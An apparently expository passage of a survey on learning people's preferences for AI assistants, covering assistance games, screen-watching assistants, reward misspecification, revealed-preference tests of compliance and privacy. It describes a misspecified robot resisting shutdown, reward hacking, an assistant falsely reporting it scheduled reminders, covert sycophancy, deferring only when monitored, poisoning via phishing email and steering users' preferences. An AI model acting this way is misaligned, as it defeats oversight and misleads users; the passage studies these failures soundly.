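The argument for waiting assumes that the assistant's prior and reward function are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which the reward function can be wrong. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates +54 instead of −50. To this robot the risky action looks better than the safe one whatever the person wants, so it treats an order to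 shut down as a mistake by the person. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average however they play.

The flight assistant could make a similar mistake. Suppose an hour is worth $10 to the client, but the assistant's prior allows only $50 or $100. The faster flight is better at either value, so the assistant would dismiss any number of refusals as slips.

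A broader prior can prevent this error. If the assistant assigns a 1% probability to $10 and 99% to $50, and assumes that the client errs one time in 20, two refusals raise the probability of $10 to 78%, which is enough to make the assistant stop. But a broader prior wouldn't correct Carey's sign error, because the faulty robot miscalculates the reward for every θ.

Another response is to check the model before relying on it. Carey discusses a 2017 proposal by Smitha Milli and others in which the robot obeys every order for a fixed period, then checks whether its model predicted those orders. Carey objects that this check catches only some kinds of error. Obeying forever has a drawback too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Milli and others also showed that a robot with a good model can serve a fallible person better than one that follows every instruction.

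Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified component rather than on the whole model being right. In the example, a robot that must obey a shutdown order leaves the person better off, but a faulty robot may still avoid the order. Rewarding robots for shutting down would make working robots shut down too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes up the idea of separate safeguards and proves that a small set of added utility functions can guarantee deference in one version of the off-switch game.

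Small errors in the model of the person may matter less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR still worked well when the simulated user was inattentive, even though its internal model didn't account for inattention. Carey's example involves a much worse error, so the two results are compatible.

### Building a house together

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player and an assistant build a house together, but only the player has the blueprint. They build on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, using ten block types, one of which is air. Both earn 1 point for each change that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and lose 1 point for each change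 in the wrong direction.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped the player. Its guesses were mostly wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might benefit from stopping the player from building.

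The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict four things: which assistant actions are promising, how much reward will follow, which block belongs in each position, and what the player will do next. A tree search then simulates possible sequences of actions. It samples the player's moves from the network's predictions and scores each result by its average reward over the possible blueprints. The researchers train the network to choose the actions the search favoured and to predict the true blueprint and the player's real moves.

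They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot. One learned to predict the player's actions, and the other also learned to imitate a human assistant. These are the results with a simulated player:

| Assistant | Player's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | None |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2% |
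| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

In a further test, 16 people each built the same house once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it would remove similar blocks after a player removed one or two wrong ones.

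The imitation-trained assistant was a fairly weak baseline because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually follows imitation training in chatbots. They argue that rating single responses does little to encourage a chatbot to ask questions, and suggest training chatbots in assistance games instead, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. A user's goal in a conversation may be vague or change, whereas a blueprint shows whether each block is right.

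### Which model of people worked

AssistanceZero needs a simulated partner to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players, using recordings of five people building houses. Two had learned to build as efficiently as possible, and one of these approximated the logit model. Three imitated the recordings. The other three used piKL, a method that starts from an imitation model and uses tree search to favour actions that make progress.

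The table shows one or two of each kind. The prediction error is the cross-entropy with the actions of people building alone, which is lower when the model gave those actions a higher probability:

| Simulated player | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
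| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The near-optimal players predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people did. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated, so it fell behind. piKL predicted almost as well and built at close to human speed, partly because the researchers had tuned the balance between imitation and planning to achieve this.

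They then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested each assistant with all eight players. Assistants trained with piKL players did best overall, and those trained with near-optimal players did worst. A wrong model of a person's behaviour can therefore lead an assistant to help badly as well as infer the wrong goals.

### Inferring preferences from a computer screen

In Minecraft, the researchers could list the possible blocks and train on thousands of houses. An assistant for everyday computer use has no such list of goals. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, therefore describe the user in ordinary sentences. Their system, GUM, turns screenshots, emails and other records into statements such as "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding", each with a confidence level. It works in five steps:

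1. **Observe.** GUM takes screenshots as the user types or clicks, and a vision model describes what happened.
2. **Audit.** A language model blocks anything the user probably wouldn't want GUM to record.
3. **Propose.** The language model writes statements about the user, with its reasons, a confidence from 1 to 10, and an estimate of how quickly each will go out of date.
4. **Retrieve.** GUM looks up earlier statements on the same subject, giving more weight to recent ones.
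5. **Revise.** The language model rewrites the old statements and adjusts their confidence in the light of the new evidence.

An assistant called Gumbo uses these statements to offer unrequested help. For each suggestion it estimates the probability p that the user will find it useful, the benefit B if they do, the cost F of a useless interruption, and the cost M of missing a chance to help. It shows the suggestion if pB − (1 − p)F is greater than −pM, or equivalently if

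p > F / (B + F + M)

For example, if B is 6, F is 4 and M is 2, the suggestion needs at least a one-in-three chance of being useful. But a language model estimates that chance as well as B, F and M, so the rule's reliability depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### How accurate the statements are

Shaikh and colleagues first tested GUM on each of 18 people's last 200 emails, and those people judged whether its statements about them were true. Five other people then ran Gumbo on their computers for five days, and it made no suggestions on the first day.

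The researchers measured whether the confidence levels were justified with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The last row of this table gives the approximate score for assigning every statement the average accuracy:

| | Emails | Screens |
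|---|---|---|
| Statements judged accurate | 76% | 79% |
| GUM's Brier score | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Same confidence for every statement | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues call GUM well calibrated in both tests, but these scores don't support that for the screen test, because always answering 50% would have scored better. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, which they consider safer than overconfidence. In the email test, every statement given the maximum confidence was accurate, so an assistant might be able to rely on the most confident statements even if the other confidence levels need adjusting.

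A system can also be accurate by stating the obvious. A version of GUM that couldn't retrieve or revise old statements was 74% accurate on emails, almost as accurate as the full system. But people preferred the full system's statements, and its confidence levels were better than those of a version without retrieval, which had a Brier score of 0.36.

Some of GUM's mistakes came from treating everything on the screen as evidence about the user. It inferred one person's interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. It also put too much weight on a recent purchase or a single hobby, and sometimes described applications that weren't on the computer. The phishing error is worrying because someone could send messages designed to make GUM infer false preferences.

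Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant got a plan for their move that took account of their budget, roommate and worries. About a fifth of suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one person that it had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do.

### Learning when to offer help

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presented Coco, a desktop assistant that uses GUM's statements as part of its memory and learns when its user wants help. A small model on the user's machine monitors the screen and decides when to intervene, and a separate agent then does the work.

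Coco learns from which suggestions the user accepts or dismisses. From these signals alone, it might learn to stay silent, and it would then get no more feedback. It therefore also looks back for moments when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and treats its earlier silence as a mistake. It uses these examples either to fine-tune the model or to rewrite its instructions.

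The researchers tested this on recorded computer tasks, with a language model playing four kinds of user. These are the F1 scores for a model with 9 billion parameters, before and after Coco rewrote its instructions:

| Simulated user | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Reserved, drafts only | 0.18 | 0.21 |

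The average rose from 0.19 to 0.48, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 5% to 25%. The learning-oriented user, who wanted help only when stuck, gained nothing from the adaptation.

Ten people then used Coco for a week. An approximate F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, and the six people who had received no helpful suggestions on the first day all got some later. The score counts a missed opportunity only when someone asks for help, so it probably overstates how well Coco did. The study also had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco.

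An assistant can also start with better guesses about its users without collecting real people's records. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated daily routines. They then adapted it to each user on the device by adjusting the model's internal activity in response to simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted.

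### Privacy and consent

These assistants work better the more data they have, so their users have a reason to keep giving up privacy. Two of the five people who tried Gumbo wanted to keep using it and thought about ways to give it more data despite their earlier concerns.

GUM's audit step follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a patient expects their doctor, but not their employer, to know about an illness. The audit step identifies what the information is, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then compares this with how the user has shared such things before. In the email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. During the screen study, the audit step let GUM store sensitive inferences about one participant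 because that person had discussed the same topics with other people, although telling someone something doesn't mean agreeing to have software record it.

Coco processes screenshots on the user's device, so they aren't sent to an outside company. But the agent that carries out tasks receives information from Coco's memory, so privacy also depends on where that agent runs. Local processing also doesn't protect users from someone who controls the computer, such as an employer. Shao and colleagues warn that the same technology could be used for surveillance. They call for explicit, informed and revocable consent, and for controls that let users inspect, correct and reset what the assistant has learned.

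Consent at installation may not be enough. Two participants in the Gumbo study sometimes forgot that the system was watching, although one had at first wondered whether to be careful about what they said. Forgetting may make people behave more naturally, and so make their behaviour easier for plain IRL to interpret, but they also reveal things without deciding to. A visible recording indicator and regular reminders would help, but would also make people more self-conscious.

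A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people whose messages appear on the screen. One participant in the email test was surprised that GUM had named some of their friends.

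## Deciding whether an inferred preference is fit to act on

An assistant might watch a client book flights, ask a few questions and conclude that the client values an hour at $33. Before the assistant spends the client's money using this estimate, someone should check that the estimate predicts the client's choices, that the assistant follows it, and that following it would be good for the client. A system can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a gambling app might predict its users' bets perfectly and offer them exactly those bets without doing them any good.

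### Checking the predictions

The simplest check is to hold some choices back. We could estimate the client's preferences from their first 80 bookings, then predict the last 20. Splitting by date is safer than splitting at random, because a random split can put the outward half of a trip in one set and the return half in the other. We also need a baseline, such as always predicting the cheapest flight.

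Held-out choices usually come from the same kinds of situation as the choices used to make the estimate. To test whether the estimate transfers to new kinds of situation, we have to hold back every choice from one kind, such as all long-haul routes or all bookings made after an airline changed its prices. An estimate that fails this test may be no more useful than a copy of the client's old habits.

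An assistant that acts on probabilities also needs good *calibration*, which means that clients accept about nine in ten of the flights it gives a 90% chance of being accepted. Suppose a wrong booking costs the client $120, and answering a question that would prevent it takes $20 worth of their time. The assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in six. If it puts the chance at 10% when it is really 30%, it will book without asking, which costs the client $36 on average. It could make this error even if it ranked all the flights correctly.

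None of these checks can distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices, such as a preference for cheap, fast flights and a preference for expensive, slow ones combined with consistently choosing the wrong flight.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad goal

We also need to know how much the client loses when the assistant acts on the inferred reward instead of the true one. This loss, called *regret*, can be large even when predictions are excellent.

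Suppose the client would pay $400 to avoid changing airports in the middle of a journey, but the assistant doesn't record airport changes. Only one itinerary in 400 involves one. In 200 held-out choices between two itineraries we would expect to see a single case, so the omission would lower the assistant's accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. The assistant then searches for the itinerary with the lowest total cost, counting each hour as $33:

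| Itinerary | Price | Hours | Inferred cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | $300 | 20 | $960 | $960 |
| Fast flight | $500 | 12 | $896 | $896 |
| Change of airport | $250 | 14 | $712 | $1,112 |

It books the third itinerary, which is the worst for the client and costs them $216 more than the fast flight would have. A more thorough search makes such a booking more likely. We would expect about five of 2,000 itineraries to include a change of airport, and these may well be cheap because other travellers dislike them too.

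A learned reward function can have low average error on the data and still lead to high regret when a system optimises it. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*. It happens mainly because optimising a reward leads a system to options that were rare in the data. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a mismatch.

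The flight example shows how both can be true. The inferred cost is wrong by $400 for one itinerary in 400, so the average error is $1. The client's loss can't exceed the error on the itinerary the assistant picks plus the error on the best one. If each kind of itinerary makes up at least 1/400 of the data, that sum is at most 400 times the average error. An average error below 5 cents would therefore guarantee a loss below $20. If airport changes were ten times rarer, the average error would have to be below half a cent for the same guarantee.

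This is a worst-case analysis. Fluri and colleagues expect that reward models built with deep learning will often do better. They leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a substitute reward *unhackable* if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. It shows that a substitute that leaves out terms of the true reward is usually hackable. Our client's inferred reward is hackable because switching from the fast flight to the one with a change of airport increases it but decreases the true reward.

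Testing an inferred preference has to include what a system does when it optimises for it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues report in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers had mainly judged a learned reward by the policy they trained alongside it, which can miss rewards that fail to train a new policy from scratch. A stricter test is to freeze the reward, train a new system on it and examine the result. By training on a frozen reward, PARED's developers found that theirs favoured long responses.

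We can't calculate regret for a real client, because we don't know their true reward function. But we can show them the assistant's top-ranked itinerary next to some ordinary ones and ask which they would take. A few of these comparisons would probably reveal the airport problem sooner than 200 ordinary choices. After correcting the reward, we should repeat the test, because the new top-ranked itinerary may depend on a different omission.

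### Whose preferences does the assistant follow?

An accurate estimate is of little use if the assistant doesn't act on it. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, treats the assistant's choices as data about this. In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the assistant chooses option x from a menu S with probability

P(x, S) = α · u(x) / Σ u(y) + (1 − α) · v(x) / Σ v(y)

where both sums run over the options on the menu. Each fraction is a logit model, with u(x) and v(x) standing for exponentials of utility. The numbers u represent the person's preferences, and v represents the assistant's own. With probability α the assistant defers to the person, and otherwise it follows its own preferences. Suleymanov calls α *compliance*, and the similarity between u and v *alignment*.

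A fully compliant assistant and a fully aligned one make the same choices, but they carry different risks. The person hardly notices if an aligned assistant's preferences drift slightly, but even a small fall in compliance can do a lot of harm if the assistant's own preferences are very different from the person's.

To separate the two, Suleymanov uses the logit model's fixed odds between any two options, which a mixture of two different logit choosers generally doesn't preserve when the menu changes. In this example from the paper, with the options relabelled as flights, we see the choices of both the person and the assistant:

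| Menu | Person chooses X, Y, Z | Assistant chooses X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| X and Y only | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The person's odds of X against Y are 3 to 2 on both menus. The assistant's odds are even on the first menu but 7 to 8 on the second, so it can't be following a single logit rule. Write a for the assistant's probabilities, h for the person's, S for the full menu and T for the pair. Suleymanov measures the instability of the assistant's odds, and then compares the assistant's odds with the person's across the same menus:

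Δ = a(X,S) a(Y,T) − a(Y,S) a(X,T) = 1/45

Φ = a(X,S) h(Y,T) + h(X,S) a(Y,T) − a(Y,S) h(X,T) − h(Y,S) a(X,T) = 2/45

Compliance is Δ/Φ, which equals α, or 1/2 here. Substituting the mixture for a cancels the terms that involve only one of the two logit rules, because each rule keeps its odds constant. This leaves α(1 − α)K in Δ and (1 − α)K in Φ, where K depends on how the two sets of preferences differ.

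Once we know α, we can remove the person's share from the assistant's choices. The assistant acting alone would choose X, Y and Z from the full menu with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so its ranking is the reverse of the person's.

If we see only the assistant's choices, we can usually recover two sets of preferences and their weights, provided there are at least four options. Each option gives a cubic equation with up to three candidate values, and we keep the values that imply the same weights for every option. But we can't tell which set belongs to whom. In Suleymanov's example, one set has a weight of 3/4 and the other 1/4, which fits an assistant that defers either three times in four or one time in four. We can therefore learn how badly the two sets conflict without learning whose preferences usually prevail.

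Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, because an assistant might defer only when someone is monitoring it. To make this comparison, researchers would have to assume which set of preferences in the field data belongs to the person.

The method also needs a lot of data. The shift from even odds to 7 to 8 would be twice its standard error only with about 2,700 choices from the full menu and 1,800 from the pair. We could collect that many from software in a laboratory, but not from one client's bookings. The odds can also shift even if the assistant is faithful. If Z is a near copy of X, a faithful assistant may divide X's share between them. In the field, both sets of preferences might belong to the client, who wants different things on business trips and on holiday.

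The assistant may also misread the menu, the set of options it is choosing from. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, give the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal. They prove under what conditions an observer can explain an assistant's recommendations by a stable ranking combined with such misreadings. Often several rankings fit the same recommendations, so every recommendation can match the person's preferences even though the assistant's own ranking differs. If its developers then corrected how it reads menus, its recommendations could get worse for that person.

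### The trade-offs in language models' decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences implied by language models' medical decisions. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of an illness and, separately, asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then fitted a logit model to find which penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral best explained the language model's decisions.

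They needed the probabilities because the same decision can fit different costs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. For a patient with a 30% chance of being ill, the expected cost is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. A model that ruled the illness out must be weighting a missed illness at less than 2.3 times a false alarm, or using a different probability.

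They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic problems. The table shows how many of a model's decisions were the best ones under different estimates of its costs:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% | 90% |
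| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models all described their own trade-offs badly, reporting that they gave missed illnesses more weight, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. The inferred weights have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they were meant to explain. High scores can also reflect a crude policy, since some models deferred almost every time.

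The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The implied trade-offs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high effort and 25% at minimal effort, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. Telling a model the true probability of illness made it defer less readily, which also changed its apparent preferences.

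These models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Anyone can run a similar check on a booking assistant by telling it that an hour is worth $33, having it choose one flight from each of many pairs, and estimating the value of an hour from its choices. If the estimate is $20, the assistant isn't following the instruction, even if it can repeat the instruction accurately.

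### What models choose when left free

One of many possible causes of such a gap is that the assistant has leanings of its own. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for such leanings in 20 language models from ten providers. They repeatedly offered each model two tasks and made it start on the one it chose. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose, so their results don't depend on whether models feel anything.

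In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features equal, they would pick the other question an estimated six times in seven, or about that. Wang and colleagues call this *covert sycophancy* because the user never sees the question the model avoided.

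The models themselves labelled which questions had unwelcome answers, and their labels agreed only moderately. The experiments also gave them no user's wishes to follow, so the results don't show that models would put their own leanings ahead of a user's request. But an assistant that decides what to raise with a client might avoid mentioning that the client's budget is too small for the trip.

More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices. Andrews cites work showing that traders could still extract money from language models by exploiting their inconsistencies, and proposes training models to satisfy the consistency axioms. Andrews points out that this training needs no human feedback, because a program can check a model's answers to invented choice problems against each other. But a consistent assistant could still be unfaithful, for example by always favouring the airline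 that pays it the highest commission.

### Is choice the right standard of welfare?

If the estimate is accurate and the assistant follows it, many economists would say that the client is better off, because the client gets what they would have chosen. The advantages of this view are that the client knows things about their life that no observer does, and that nobody has to impose a theory of what makes a life go well.

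People sometimes choose by mistake. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to allow for this while keeping choice as the standard. Under their rule, B is better than A for a person if they sometimes choose B when both are available and never choose A. Before applying the rule, the analyst discards choices for which there is separate evidence of error, for example that the person misunderstood the options, but may not discard a choice just because they disapprove of it. If a client always picks flight B over flight A except on a website that misstates B's duration, the analyst discards the choices made on that website and concludes that B is better for the client.

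The rule is of little help when choices conflict and there is no sign of error. The walker who gave in to donuts may have fully understood both options. The rule also does not rank two flights if the client has taken each at least once, as they eventually would under the logit model. An analyst using that model would treat the rarer choice as noise and rank the flights anyway. This gives an assistant more guidance, but it discounts some choices without evidence that they were mistakes.

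People also choose things for reasons other than their own welfare, such as when they take an exhausting flight to help a friend move house. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore distinguish between preferences about one's own life, preferences about what is best overall, and the answers a researcher happens to collect. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answers are evidence that they would enjoy it, but not that they think it acceptable, all things considered.

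Some objections to the idea of revealed preference itself, like Hausman's, concern the role of beliefs. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) replies that these objections show only that we need a limited account of how the person sees the options. If a client choosing between a 20-hour flight and a 12-hour one thinks the shorter flight takes 18 hours, we can describe the choice as one between a 20-hour flight and what they took to be an 18-hour one. Preference can still mean a pattern in choices between options described this way.

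A critic can answer that people also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as whether their connection leaves on time. An assistant needs to know about these because it may be able to affect them. Thoma's argument also doesn't settle whether people are always better off with what they choose, because it supports only a way of modelling choices.

### Preferences that adapt to hardship

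Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Suppose a wheelchair user has stopped flying because airlines kept damaging their chair. An assistant would infer that they dislike flying and would predict their bookings very well, but it would never mention an airline that handles wheelchairs properly. Bernheim and Rangel's rule of discarding mistaken choices would not help here, because the wheelchair user understood their options and chose sensibly among them.

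*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to feminist and critical race scholarship that extends this argument to whole groups. On this view, unequal power shapes what people want in matters such as work, care and risk, so their existing preferences are a poor measure of what would be good for them.

This argument is dangerous because it lets an outsider dismiss almost anything a person wants. Many people also adapt in ways they are glad of, as when someone who moves to a small town comes to love it. A less intrusive response is to offer the missing option and see whether the person takes it. The assistant could tell the wheelchair user about the better airline, then accept their answer.

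### Norms instead of preferences

Most alignment research treats preferences as a good enough substitute for values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% did not define values and 82% used preferences in their place. The sample probably overrepresents methods based on preferences, because it was drawn from papers citing four well-known works, three of which concern learning from human feedback.

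Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this substitution fails for assistants with a broad role. People build their preferences out of values and reasons, and some of those values can't be traded against each other at a fixed rate. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no ranking for an assistant to discover. Preferences also depend on context, so a reward function learned from one part of a person's life may not apply in another.

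Their alternative is to align an assistant with the norms of its role, much as we judge doctors or teachers by the norms of theirs. A good assistant, in their account, admits what it doesn't know about the person and helps with hard choices without pretending there is a best answer. It also leaves room for people's values to develop and respects the interests of others. Preferences remain useful evidence, but satisfying them is no longer the ultimate goal. They argue that training already works partly like this, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

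They accept that learning a reward function can be reasonable for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort. So their argument doesn't count against estimating the value of an hour to choose a client's flight, but it does count against using that estimate to decide whether the client should travel to a funeral.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the target should be what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because it doesn't help when someone's values really change or when their informed preferences are still incomplete. Defenders can also count moral concerns and concern for others as preferences, which answers the charge that preferences are selfish but not that they are incomplete.

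A more serious reply is that developers would have to learn the norms from people's judgements, which can be inconsistent, mistaken or shaped by circumstances, just as choices can. Someone also has to decide which norms apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them, but an assistant that follows agreed norms could still override an unusual client who knows what they want.

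### When the system changes what it measures

All of these standards become harder to apply if the assistant influences the preferences it is supposed to serve. Suppose it shows the client mostly slow, cheap flights for a year, and the value they put on an hour falls from $33 to $15. Paying $200 more for a flight that saves eight hours would have left them $64 better off before, but would now leave them $80 worse off. By the client's new preferences, the assistant is right to recommend the slow flight. It may also predict their choices better than before, because it has made them easier to predict.

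Judging the assistant by the client's original preferences would remove the incentive to manipulate the client, but would count it as a failure if the client learned to enjoy something new. Using the client's latest preferences instead would reward the assistant for making the client easy to please. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that we need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, and acknowledge that there is no obvious way to do so.

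Asking people questions can change their answers, and can even create the preference that a question seems to uncover. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people judge the same medical treatment differently when a description gives survival rates instead of death rates. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Choosing questions by information gain gives some protection against these effects, but only if the behavioural model correctly identifies which questions the person finds easy.

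Since some influence on preferences is unavoidable, Kanwal and Tran propose that developers control it. They want preferences to develop in ways that people endorse on reflection, with accurate information and without manipulation. They note that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately. But those institutions answer to the public, at least in principle, whereas a company that steers its users' values may profit from the direction it chooses.

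Developers can at least measure the influence. They could give a random group of clients a broad selection of flights and the rest the assistant's usual shortlist. A year later, they could compare the value each group puts on an hour of their time. If the groups differ, the developers could tell clients what happened and ask whether they are happy with the change. A client who isn't should be able to reset the estimate and see the broader selection again.
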